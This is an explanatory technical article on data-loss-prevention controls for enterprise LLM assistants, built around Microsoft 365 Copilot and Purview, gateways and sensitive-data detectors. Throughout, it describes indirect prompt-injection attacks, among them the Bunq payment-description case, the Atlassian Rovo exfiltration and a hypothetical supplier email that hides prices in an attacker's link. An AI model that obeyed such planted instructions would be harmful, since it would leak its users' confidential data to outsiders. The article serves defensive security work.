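# Enforcing data-leak controls on LLM prompts that contain untrusted retrieved text

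## How sensitive and untrusted text end up in one prompt

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that detects when protected data is being transferred and allows, alters or blocks the transfer. Microsoft, for example, offers it for email, chat, office documents, laptops and shared folders. A typical use is to stop someone from sending a spreadsheet of card numbers as an attachment. The term sometimes covers an organisation's whole programme for protecting sensitive data, as in Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*.

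DLP rules depend on data classes, which are categories such as public, internal, confidential or payment data that each have their own handling rule. Some files and messages carry a sensitivity label, a stored mark of their class. If there is no label, a data classifier has to determine from the text whether it contains data of a protected class.

These rules now also have to govern text sent to large language models. A company assistant uses a model to answer employees' questions from the company's own mail, files and records. To do this, it copies passages from those sources into the prompt, the text it sends to the model. Some of the passages are confidential. Others came from outside the company, and their writers may have worded them to steer the model. A DLP rule for an assistant therefore has to protect confidential passages in a prompt that an adversary may have partly written.

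### From a question to a sequence of tokens

Microsoft documents how Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant in Word, PowerPoint and other office programs, handles an employee's question. Before sending the question to a model, Copilot searches the company's stored data and adds what it finds, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the employee. According to Microsoft's help pages, the added material can come from emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and anything the employee attaches. Microsoft's training material also describes a stage after the model answers, in which Copilot may run further searches, carry out security and privacy reviews, and generate commands for the program in use.

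Retrieved text consists of passages that a search step adds to the prompt. In the usual design, the search step divides documents into short passages, scores each one by how closely its subject matches the question, and keeps the few with the highest scores. The score does not reflect who wrote a passage or whether the employee needs it. Copilot also limits retrieval to what the signed-in employee has permission to open. This filter provides real protection, but it still lets through a payroll note saved in a folder open to all staff and every message in the employee's inbox, whoever sent it.

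Untrusted text is text that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered, and it can be stored in a company's own systems. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at a Dutch online bank in which the attacker only had to send the victim two cents, with instructions for the bank's assistant in the payment's description field. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the payment record from the bank's own transaction store, including the instructions, and its answer was used to deliver a phishing attack.

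The prompt combines retrieved text with the employee's question and the developer's system instructions, which are standing directions on how the assistant should behave. It may also contain tool results, which are the output of functions, such as a web search or calendar lookup, that the application runs when the model calls them.

Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* shows how these pieces become one sequence. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template turns the list into a single string, usually with special markers where a message begins or ends. Software then splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model only continues the sequence. The markers vary between models, even those trained from the same base model. They also separate messages less reliably than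 they appear to. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

When the model calls a tool, the application adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. A single question can therefore produce several prompts, each longer than the one before, and untrusted text can enter in any round.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary between data and instructions

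Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts for the author of that text. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the name in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces both attacks to mixing trusted and untrusted content.

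The analogy with SQL injection does not extend to prevention. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models offer nothing equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves. On this view, developers can reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit its damage, but they may never be able to rule it out.

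In the first attacks, the attacker was the user typing into the chat window. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker needs no access to the assistant and can instead plant instructions where the assistant will later retrieve them. They named this indirect prompt injection. The attacker can put the text on a web page for a search to find, or email it to someone whose assistant processes mail. In a demonstration on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, planted instructions led the model to draw out the user's real name over several friendly turns and then offer a link containing the name. In another, on a mock email assistant the researchers had built, one incoming message made the model read the user's address book and forward the message. The researchers gave no success rates, and the models they used are long out of date,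 but attackers can still plant instructions in text that assistants retrieve.

Part of the reason is that the first layer of an ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a quoted document. The model then has to infer the difference from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applied a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the application had marked as data. It compared the altered models, of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with ordinary ones whose prompts already had markers and a written notice of which part was data. Average attack success fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one set of injected instructions and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. That is a good result for a small change made without any training against attacks, but the protection is still much weaker than that of a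 parameterised query.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that four models identified the parts of a prompt more by writing style than by the role markers around them. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the markers. They then placed real user messages inside the markers for tool results, which is roughly where a command hidden in a retrieved document would sit. Across the four models, the probe still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% to user text and at most 20% to tool text.

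The same measure tracked how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, the command stayed the same and only the wording around it changed. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe scored the command as least like user text to 70% when it scored the command as most like user text. Some of the most effective wordings stated that the text came from the user. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work, so the mechanism may work differently in the strongest current models. Those models are still vulnerable to such attacks: *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it covers, including Google's Gemini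 4 Carbon.

Marking retrieved text as data still makes attacks less likely to succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as sound engineering practice, but says they create no hard security boundary. Developers should therefore design the rest of the system on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

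### Two leaks that need different rules

Protected data can leave a company through an assistant in two ways, and a rule that stops one may do nothing about the other.

In a provider leak, protected data reaches the outside company that runs the model. This can happen without an attacker. An employee pastes a customer list into a question, or the search step retrieves a confidential file, and the data leaves when the application sends the prompt. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in employees trying to upload sensitive data. Whether a transfer counts as a leak depends on the company's rules and its contract with the provider. Many companies allow internal text to go to a provider but forbid payment data.

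The usual place to enforce such a rule is a gateway, a service through which all of an organisation's model requests pass. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which in September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and gave access to over 100 models. For applications whose data classification requires it, the gateway checks prompts for personal and payment data inside PayPal's own boundary, before it contacts any vendor. Each application has its own rules for what happens when the check finds such data. The gateway fails closed, meaning that it blocks the request if it cannot complete the check.

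The other is the outsider leak, in which the model's output carries protected data to an outsider with no right to it. This can happen even if the provider handled the data correctly and under contract. The data leaves afterwards through an exit route, which is any way model output can reach an outsider, such as a link, an image request, a tool call or a shared file. A model could in principle cause such a leak by accident, but security teams worry about prompt injection. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* documents such an attack at Atlassian, whose products store work tickets and internal documents for other companies. Injected instructions caused Atlassian's assistant to send tickets and documents to an attacker's server, bypassing the controls that customers can set on web search.

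Willison writes that an assistant is exposed to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted text, and has a way to send data outside. An assistant that answers questions from company mail meets the first two conditions by design. It can easily meet the third without anyone noticing, since a clickable link is enough. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) described, needed only an email to exploit all three.

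Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft, but some are much harder to give up than others. Without private data, the assistant cannot answer most of the questions the company bought it for, and without outside text, it cannot read incoming mail or the web. Blocking its ability to send data out limits it least, and vendors have mostly done this. Willison observes that they fixed almost all the cases he had collected by the middle of 2025, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Theft is possible where all the conditions hold, but this doesn't show how often an attempt will work.

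A company that runs a model on its own machines, as PayPal does with some open-weight models, has no provider leak for the prompts it handles there. This does not reduce the outsider leak, which can still happen if a prompt contains an outsider's instructions and the answer can include a link. Similarly, stripping every link from the answers does not keep a card number in the question from reaching an outside provider.

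### A question about a supplier contract

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing company asks the company's assistant when a supplier's contract comes up for renewal and how the agreed prices compare with last year's. The assistant uses an outside provider's model. The assistant's search step returns three passages that mention the supplier.

The buyer needs the price file. The salary note, which covers the pay of the staff who manage the contract, is there because someone in personnel mistakenly saved it in a folder that the whole company can open. The email came from an outside address much like the supplier's own. The search step found it because it opens with an ordinary sentence about renewal dates. Further down, it contains an instruction to take the figures from any price file, add them to the end of a web address on the sender's server, and present the result to the reader as a link to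 the full contract terms.

After the system instructions, which hold nothing secret, the prompt contains four segments.

| Segment | Data class | Origin | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's question | Internal | The buyer | The buyer; the model provider |
| Price file | Confidential | Purchasing department | Purchasing staff; the model provider only without the actual prices |
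| Salary note | Internal, personnel only | Personnel department | Personnel staff |
| Email | Internal | Outside sender, so untrusted | The buyer; the model provider |

Most DLP rules rely on the data class column, where the email looks harmless because the company treats received mail as internal and allows it to go to the provider. Only the email's origin shows that it is the one segment that could cause the others to be sent elsewhere. In this example, the outsider leak is the link, and the provider leak is the transfer of the prices and the salary note to the provider, which happens even without the hostile email.

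A check could run at four points between the question and the link. At retrieval, the passages are still separate items, each with a file name, an owner and perhaps a label, so a rule can use these facts as well as the text. Since November 2024, Microsoft has let companies bar Copilot from processing files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels. Such a rule would remove the salary note if somebody had labelled it. A rule about senders could remove the email, but also many legitimate ones.

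The assembled prompt is the first text that contains both what the buyer typed and what the search step found, and checking it is the last chance to prevent the provider leak. PayPal's gateway inspects requests at this point. However, the separate items are now one text. Unless the application sends the origin of each segment with the request, which is the first step in information-flow control, a data classifier can judge only by the wording, some of which the outsider wrote. An injection detector, which decides whether text contains instructions aimed at the model, can run on the assembled prompt or earlier on each retrieved passage. A rule can also apply to a single destination. For example, Microsoft has a DLP control in preview that stops Copilot from using external web search when the prompt contains items such as card or passport numbers.

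An output check runs after the provider has already received the prompt, so it can only prevent the leak to an outsider. Protected data in an answer is weak evidence of such a leak, because the buyer works in purchasing and is entitled to see the prices. A filter that blocked every answer containing a confidential price would make the assistant useless for this question, but one that allowed prices would also let the hostile link through.

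A check at the exit route can compare the data with its destination. The rule allows prices to appear on the buyer's screen, but not inside a web address on an unknown server. The check has to cover every exit, including those that data can take before the final answer. For example, the injected text might ask for a web search with the prices as the search terms. Some of this traffic may not pass through the gateway. PayPal uses a separate platform to govern the tools its assistants may reach, so a company with that arrangement has to set its exit rules in two places.

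## Keeping material out before the prompt is assembled

Text that never enters the prompt cannot leak through the assistant or steer it, so the first task is to filter at retrieval. While the retrieved passages are still separate, an assistant can drop those the employee has no right to open, then those with certain sensitivity labels, then those from certain senders or sources.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a well-documented example, and independent administrators have tested several of its filters. Companies configure most of these filters in Microsoft Purview, a suite of data protection tools.

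### What access rights leave in

Copilot's access filter applies the company's existing permissions, including any old mistakes in them. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can read a document library because someone added a project group to it three years earlier. The library holds board papers labelled Highly Confidential. When the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises those papers, even though every access check has worked as designed. Before Copilot, the analyst would probably have had to know where the papers were stored to find them.

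Stolen accounts make this worse. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without DLP rules Copilot processes every document the user can access, whatever its classification, so an intruder with one employee's login can quickly search them all. One remedy is Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides whole sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, from Copilot.

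Even flawless permissions would not keep a hostile email and a confidential file out of the same prompt, because an access check compares one item with one reader. In the supplier example, the check correctly lets the buyer open the price file, because the buyer works in purchasing, and the email, because the sender addressed it to the buyer. The danger comes from combining them in one prompt, where the email's instructions can affect what the model does with the prices. A permission on a single item cannot rule out that combination. Read permissions also don't limit who can write to the buyer's inbox.

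### Excluding items by label

Purview's label rule stops Copilot from using the content of items with chosen labels. The rule does not change permissions, so the employee can still open such an item directly. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that Copilot notifies the employee that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy.

The rule has several gaps. It covers emails only if they were sent on or after 1 January 2025, and it does not cover calendar invitations. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Copilot checks the rule when a file opens, so a label added during editing has no effect until the file is next opened. Until 2026 the rule also missed files outside SharePoint and OneDrive, because Microsoft's software looked up each label through the file's address in those two services. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be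 able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, the program that has the file open now supplies the label, so the rule also covers files on an employee's own disk. Microsoft (2026) listed this change as launched by 17 July.

A blocked item can still show up by name. In 2025 Microsoft announced that DLP could prevent Copilot from "even mentioning" files with chosen labels, but its documentation says that such items may appear in an answer's citations. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports a small test with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Revealing the name does little harm for many files, but a title like "Plant closure, March" gives away most of the secret,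 and injected instructions could in principle make Copilot pass it on.

Uploads are a larger gap, because DLP checks the words an employee types but not the files they attach. If a request to summarize a labelled file fails, the employee can download the file, attach it and ask again.

Companies that need a stronger block can use labels that encrypt a file and specify what each reader may do with it. Bertram notes that Copilot needs the right to extract text as well as the right to view it, so a label that withholds the extraction right stops summaries everywhere, including in places that the DLP rule does not cover. It also stops people from copying text out of the file, so this method is suitable for a few files that no machine should read.

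Another label setting stops the Office programs from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that the setting has covered every such feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint since October, including for existing labels. But Bertram points out that it leaves the content available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat, and that it disables automatic labelling and DLP warnings in the programs where it works.

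### A correct label and a failed rule

Correct labels alone do not keep confidential material out of a prompt. In early 2026, a fault that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324 caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails marked confidential in companies whose DLP rules should have excluded them.

According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, customers first reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft published an advisory on 3 February, and it was rolling out a fix by 10 February. According to CPO Magazine, press coverage began on 18 February, and the fault may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February. It is unclear when the fault began.

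The advisory described the cause only as a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders, including the inbox, appear to have been unaffected. In a statement to Fox News, Microsoft narrowed the scope to emails written by the user and stored in those two folders in desktop Outlook. It added that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact".

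A label rule is meant to keep content away from the model even when the user has access to it. During the fault, the policies were intact only in that nobody had changed them. They had no effect on two folders, so confidential text entered prompts that could also contain an outsider's instructions. The point about access is still fair, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that an outsider obtained any of the mail.

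A company could have found this fault by asking Copilot about a labelled test message in each folder. Checking the labels would not have revealed it, because they were correct. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros similarly criticizes Microsoft's own testing, saying that Sent Items was easy to check because confidential messages obviously end up there. The site also asked Microsoft to say publicly whether the error had always been there or came with a later change. This matters to customers because if an update can break a working rule, a single test at installation is little evidence that the rule still works a month later.

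The status display in Purview is no substitute for such a test. According to Microsoft's documentation, a changed rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) set up a rule to keep external email away from Copilot, and it took days to work even though Purview reported that synchronisation was complete. Redmond was testing a preview and attributes the delay to background processing.

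### Excluding outside senders

The rule that Redmond tested is the first of Copilot's DLP controls based on who wrote the text. Microsoft released it as a preview in June 2026 and lists prompt injection in the documentation as a reason to use it. The rule is off by default. itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) reproduces the notice in which Microsoft postponed general release by six months, to January and February 2027.

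Purview compares the sender's domain with the company's registered domains. If it is not among them, Copilot does not summarise the email, draw on it for an answer or cite it. This is stricter than the label rule, which can leave a blocked item in the citations. Purview never inspects the body of the email, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the instructions, whereas rewording might get them past an injection detector, which has to judge the text.

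The rule works only when the sender's domain shows who wrote the text. If a colleague forwards the supplier's email, the new message has an internal sender and passes, with the outsider's instructions still in it. Mail from a colleague's account that an attacker has taken over also passes. The rule doesn't cover text outside email, such as a web page or a supplier's document that someone saved in a shared folder. The attack on the Dutch bank Bunq came through a payment description in the bank's own records, which no rule about email senders would have blocked.

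The rule also removes much legitimate material. Purchasing, sales and support staff deal mainly with people outside the company, and summarising their inboxes is one of the more useful things an assistant can do for them. With the rule on, the buyer's assistant loses every email from the real supplier as well as the false supplier's email. The condition has no list of trusted partners that could exempt the real supplier. Such a list would improve the assistant's answers, but it would also let in hostile text from any partner whose account an attacker had taken over.

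A company can soften the rule's effect by applying it to only some employees, which the preview allows (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). People who handle acquisitions or payroll have the most to lose from a hostile email and may rarely need Copilot to read outside mail. A support team may be better served by an assistant that reads outside mail but can retrieve very little confidential data. Buyers are harder to protect because they need both outside mail and confidential data.

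### Web search as a source and as an exit

Web search brings outsiders' text into the prompt, but it also sends text out, because Copilot writes a query and passes it to Bing. Purview's web-search rule covers the outgoing query. If the rule blocks a search because of a card number, for example, Copilot still answers from internal sources. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) distinguishes this rule from a stricter one with the same condition, which blocks the whole question. The two rules differ in a single setting, so an administrator who copies one to make the other can easily enforce the wrong one.

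Both rules check only what the employee typed. The buyer's question about renewal dates contains nothing sensitive, so web search stays available. If the hostile email then told Copilot to search for the prices, the web search rule would not stop it, because the prices came from a retrieved file. The rule also doesn't block hostile text on the pages that a permitted search returns. It helps when an employee carelessly types sensitive data, but it offers little protection against an attacker.

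### Deny lists and allow lists

A filter can use a deny list, which blocks only what is listed, or an allow list, which admits only what is listed. Purview's label rule is a deny list, while its sender rule works as an allow list of the company's own domains. The table applies both to the supplier example, with a real email from the supplier added. In this example, the price file is assumed to have a Confidential label and the other items no label.

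| Passage the buyer may open | Deny list: exclude Confidential | Allow list: only Internal or Confidential labels | Exclude outside senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price file | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Salary note | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Hostile email | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Real supplier's email | Kept | Removed | Removed |

The deny list removes the one file the buyer needs and keeps both the misplaced salary note and the hostile email. The allow list gives a safer prompt, but the buyer may miss a renewal notice from the real supplier. The allow list also sends the whole price file to the model provider, although the company's rule forbids sending the actual prices. A label applies to an entire file, so no label rule can keep the file and leave out the prices.

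The two lists also handle missing labels differently. A deny list lets an unlabelled confidential file into the prompt without warning anyone. If an allow list keeps out a harmless file because it has no label, the employee gets a worse answer. Employees complain about bad answers, so the company hears about the error. This is a good reason to prefer an allow list for data whose loss would be serious, provided that most useful files already have labels.

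In Purview that condition is hard to avoid. An administrator can approximate an allow list by excluding every label except the permitted ones, but files without a label still get through. Bertram notes that no rule can be written to catch all unlabelled files, so the company has to label them. A November 2026 post on Microsoft's *information protection and governance* blog announces an increase in the automatic labelling limit from 100,000 to 500,000 files a day per customer. Labelling 20 million files would then take 40 days instead of 200. Microsoft is also previewing a faster but cruder method, in which a SharePoint library applies its default label to all the files already in it. This would cover a forgotten contract in the purchasing library, but it would mislabel a salary note saved in the wrong folder.

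### Labels on the files Copilot writes

Copilot also creates documents, which later searches can retrieve. Without a label, a summary of a confidential file would escape a rule that blocks the original. Copilot in Word has passed on labels since early 2024, and Microsoft's release of 1 July 2026 extended this to files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates. Copilot now gives such a file the highest label in the data it used. If it cannot apply a label, it notifies the user, who should decide how to classify the file before sharing it.

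Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, used invented data about an acquisition to test whether a file created by Copilot keeps the conversation's sensitivity label. The conversation showed the label Highly Confidential, and Kusenberg asked for a Word report without mentioning labels. The finished file had the same label when opened in Word. Copilot also wrote that the document kept its classification, but Kusenberg rightly does not count that as evidence, since the model could have written that whether or not it was true. The test covers one file type and one successful case, and Kusenberg warns against assuming that every agent and file format behaves the same way.

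Inheritance marks the output but does not restrict what Copilot reads. It also depends on the source labels, so a report based on the price file becomes Confidential, while one based only on the unlabelled salary note inherits no label. Taking the highest label is cautious, but it means one confidential source can restrict a long, otherwise harmless report.

The inherited label does not record that an outsider wrote part of the source. If Copilot summarises the hostile email in a Word file and repeats its instruction, the result is an internal document by an employee. The sender rule covers only email, so it would not exclude this document from the next prompt. Closing this gap requires a second label, for trust, that passes from source to output in the same way. Such labels are part of information-flow control.

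### The planned rule for unlabelled files

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced a rule that would not need labels. When Copilot retrieves a file, Purview would check it for data such as bank or identity numbers, and DLP could then keep the file out of the answer. Copilot would also refuse questions when attached or linked files contain such data, which would close much of the upload gap. The preview is due in January 2027. Until then, attached and linked files remain unscanned, according to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026) on the blog Information security and compliance.

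Excluding sensitive files without relying on labels still requires classifying them beforehand. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), the version for Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, covers files and emails that Purview has already classified. Purview classifies content when people create, open or share it, so it may never have examined a file left untouched for years, even though Copilot can still retrieve it. To cover such files, Microsoft plans to run a baseline scan of old content and repeat scans whenever its detectors change.

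The planned rule also leaves the decision to a data classifier that reads the text, rather than to a person who labels it. Software can find a card number by its fixed format. But the salary note may contain only a few names and round figures, and if the classifier misses them, the note will enter the prompt, just as it did when the label was missing.

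## Finding sensitive data in the assembled prompt

A data classifier at the gateway can usually examine only the text of the assembled prompt. Pattern matching can find a card number that nobody has listed in advance, but it cannot identify a column of prices as confidential. Comparing the prompt with a stored table of the company's prices can, if the table is up to date.

Researchers usually report a detector's recall, the share of protected items it finds. A detector with a recall of 0.90 misses one protected item in ten.

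### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, such as sixteen digits with optional spaces or hyphens. Many sixteen-digit strings are not card numbers, so detectors usually add the Luhn check. Card issuers choose the last digit of each number so that it passes this check. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the unchanged digits. The total for a valid number is divisible by 10.

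The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes the check. Doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s gives one 8 and seven 2s, which total 22, and the other eight 1s bring the sum to 30. The number 1234-5678-9012-3456 fails because its doubled digits come to 32 and the others also come to 32, for a sum of 64.

About one random sixteen-digit string in ten passes the Luhn checksum, so the check removes roughly 90% of accidental matches. It tests only the arithmetic, so a number that isn't a payment card can still pass. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of an order number that happens to be 4111 1111 1111 1111. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) To avoid such false alarms, many products also require a supporting word nearby, such as "card" or "payment". They then miss more real card numbers, because people often paste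 a number without saying what it is.

A strict check also misses a card number with one mistyped digit and cannot recognise a card's last four digits on their own. Hsu and Berlin trained their detector, a small model built at Cisco, to flag both when the text presents them as card details. They leave the checksum to a later step, where a company can decide whether an invalid number matters.

No pattern would help with the price file in the supplier example, because a confidential price has the same format as any other price.

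### Matching against the company's own records

Exact data matching looks for values the company has listed in advance. Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types* describes a source table with one record per row and columns such as family name and date of birth. Before uploading the table, the company applies a hash function, which turns each value into a string that is hard to reverse. The detector hashes candidate values from each prompt in the same way and looks for the results in the uploaded table.

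The detector first searches for values from one column, the primary field, then looks for supporting values within a set number of characters. A date of birth alone could belong to thousands of people, but one near the matching name and customer number probably comes from the customer file. Trellix's *Exact data matching* gives the same reason for requiring several fields from one record.

This method produces few false alarms because it flags only values in the table. It misses sensitive values that aren't in the table, such as the details of a customer who joined after the last upload. Changing one character of a value also gives a completely different hash. Netskope therefore hashes a normalised form of each value, so that differences such as capitalisation need not prevent a match. The method still misses a price that someone has rounded or written out in words.

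Microsoft recommends a primary field with a distinctive format, such as a card number. Prices make a poor primary field because figures like 14.20 often appear in harmless text. For the price file, the company could use the part number as the primary field and the price as supporting evidence.

The hashes need protection too. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone who obtains plain hashes of such numbers can recover the originals by hashing every possibility and comparing the results. Microsoft mixes in a salt, a random value that defeats this attack as long as the attacker does not have it. Netskope lists salting as optional.

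A document fingerprint applies a similar idea to running text. In a common design, the software hashes every sequence of, say, eight consecutive words in a protected document, then does the same to the prompt and measures the overlap. A copied paragraph still matches after someone changes a few words, because most of the sequences are intact. A summary in new wording shares almost none of them, so the software misses it.

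A retrieved 200-word passage from a 10,000-word contract contains 193 of the contract's 9,993 runs, or about 2%, so a rule with a threshold of half the document would miss it. The company can instead measure how much of the passage matches, but standard legal clauses that also appear in public contracts will then cause false alarms.

### Models that use the surrounding words

A named-entity model marks words that name things such as people, addresses and accounts. Because it has learned from examples, it can use the surrounding words to tell a phone number from a part number. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) describes one such model, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. It marks eight categories, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

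They measured how much the model relies on context by giving it about 1,200 short English examples in each of three versions. One version had a clue just before the value, such as "This is my home landline number", another had the clue just after it, and the third had no clue. The table gives the recall for some categories.

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
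| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

Elsewhere, the model card gives a recall of 0.956 for an English set of the same size and description as the "clue before" set, and does not explain the difference, so the gaps between the columns are more informative than the exact recall figures. The gaps are very large for phone numbers and dates, even though the values were just as visible without the clue.

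In another test, a code word was introduced early in the text as standing for an account number, but the number itself appeared only much later. Recall fell as the gap grew. In each layer of the model, a token can draw directly on only the 128 tokens to either side, although information can travel further through several layers. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of this kind.

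A model can also find the right digits but give them the wrong category. Hsu and Berlin quote a German request to pay diploma fees with a sixteen-digit card number. One competing detector labeled the number a tax identifier, and another labeled it a phone number. If a company blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers, the second mistake lets the card number out.

Most named-entity detectors look only for personal data. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) criticises existing methods for this and for treating every value of a type as equally sensitive. Such detectors treat a receptionist's published phone number the same as a patient's private one, and they miss the purchasing department's prices.

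Topic classifiers can detect more kinds of sensitive data because they classify a whole text by subject instead of marking words in it. Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection* (2025) lists content topics such as source code, financial information and customer data, as well as intentions such as trying to extract personal data. Such a classifier could recognise the price file as financial information without a fixed format to search for. It would struggle to distinguish confidential prices from a published price list, because the topic is the same.

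Sensitive data may also be harder to detect in long prompts. *pplx-pii-masking*, a detector from the AI search company Perplexity, scores a conversation's sensitivity from the average of the model's internal representations of all the tokens. One confidential sentence among ten harmless pages may barely change that average, though training can partly compensate.

### When retrieval cuts off the heading

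Because retrieval works with short passages, the words that make a value sensitive may end up in a different passage from the value. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *RedactionBench* that the details in a quarterly financial report can look harmless until "DO NOT DISTRIBUTE - INTERNAL MEMO" appears at the top. If retrieval returns only a table from page four, that heading never reaches the classifier.

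In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) measured how often this kind of separation happens in a 780-page financial report from an Indian state government. They were studying wrong answers rather than data leaks, so they looked for the headings that give each figure's unit and year. The heading with the unit was typically 13 lines above the figure, and at most 143. When they cut the report into passages of 800 characters, 67.4% of the passages with figures had lost the unit. The share fell to 18.0% at 2,000 characters and 5.4% at 4,000.

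Copying the unit and year headings into each passage reduced the loss of units to 0.3% at 2,000 characters. Even so, between 27% and 30% of the passages with figures had no year at any size tested. These percentages come from one unusually table-heavy document and will not apply to ordinary office files. But a confidentiality marking is often further from the data than a unit, since many documents show it only on the first page.

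Suppose the price file begins with the line "Confidential: purchasing only" and a row of column headings, but the search step returns a later passage containing only part numbers and figures. The table shows what each detector would probably do.

| Detector | Whole price file | Passage without headings |
|---|---|---|
| Card-number pattern | No match | No match |
| Exact match on part number and price | Match | Match |
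| Fingerprint, as a share of the file | Match | Miss |
| Fingerprint, as a share of the passage | Match | Match |
| Named-entity model for personal data | No match | No match |
| Topic classifier | Probably a match | Uncertain |
| Language model with a written policy | Match, because of the marking | Uncertain |

Methods that compare the text with stored records still work when the text is separated from its heading, because they don't use the heading, while the more flexible methods lose the evidence they depend on. This gives a company good reason to use exact matching or fingerprints on its most valuable files, even if a language model checks everything else.

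Overlapping passages help a little. Hsu and Berlin split long training texts into chunks of 512 tokens that share 128 tokens with the next chunk, so a clue just before a boundary appears in both. But a passage will still lack a heading from several pages earlier. It is more reliable to classify the whole file before splitting it and store the result with every passage. The gateway can use that result only if the application sends it with the prompt.

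Joining passages causes its own errors. The word "payment" at the end of one passage can make a harmless sixteen-digit order number at the start of the next look like a card number. An outsider who writes one of the passages can deliberately add misleading context.

### A language model with a written policy

A company can write its rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them, instead of training a classifier for each kind of data. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested this on prompts to coding assistants. Before a developer's prompt reaches the coding model, a separate model checks it against the policy and returns allow, block or review.

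The policy is a 106-line text file. It lists eight categories, including passwords and keys, personal data, customers' confidential information and prompt injection, and defines when to block. It also contains 12 worked examples in English, Korean and Japanese, and an instruction to treat the developer's message only as content to classify. A hostile message may still override that instruction. If the model times out or returns an unrecognised answer, the system is designed to block the message.

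The main attraction of the method is that security staff could change a rule by editing the text, without retraining anything. Park and colleagues spent about 15 minutes improving their draft and added ten lines, including a rule to block text with Korean confidentiality markings.

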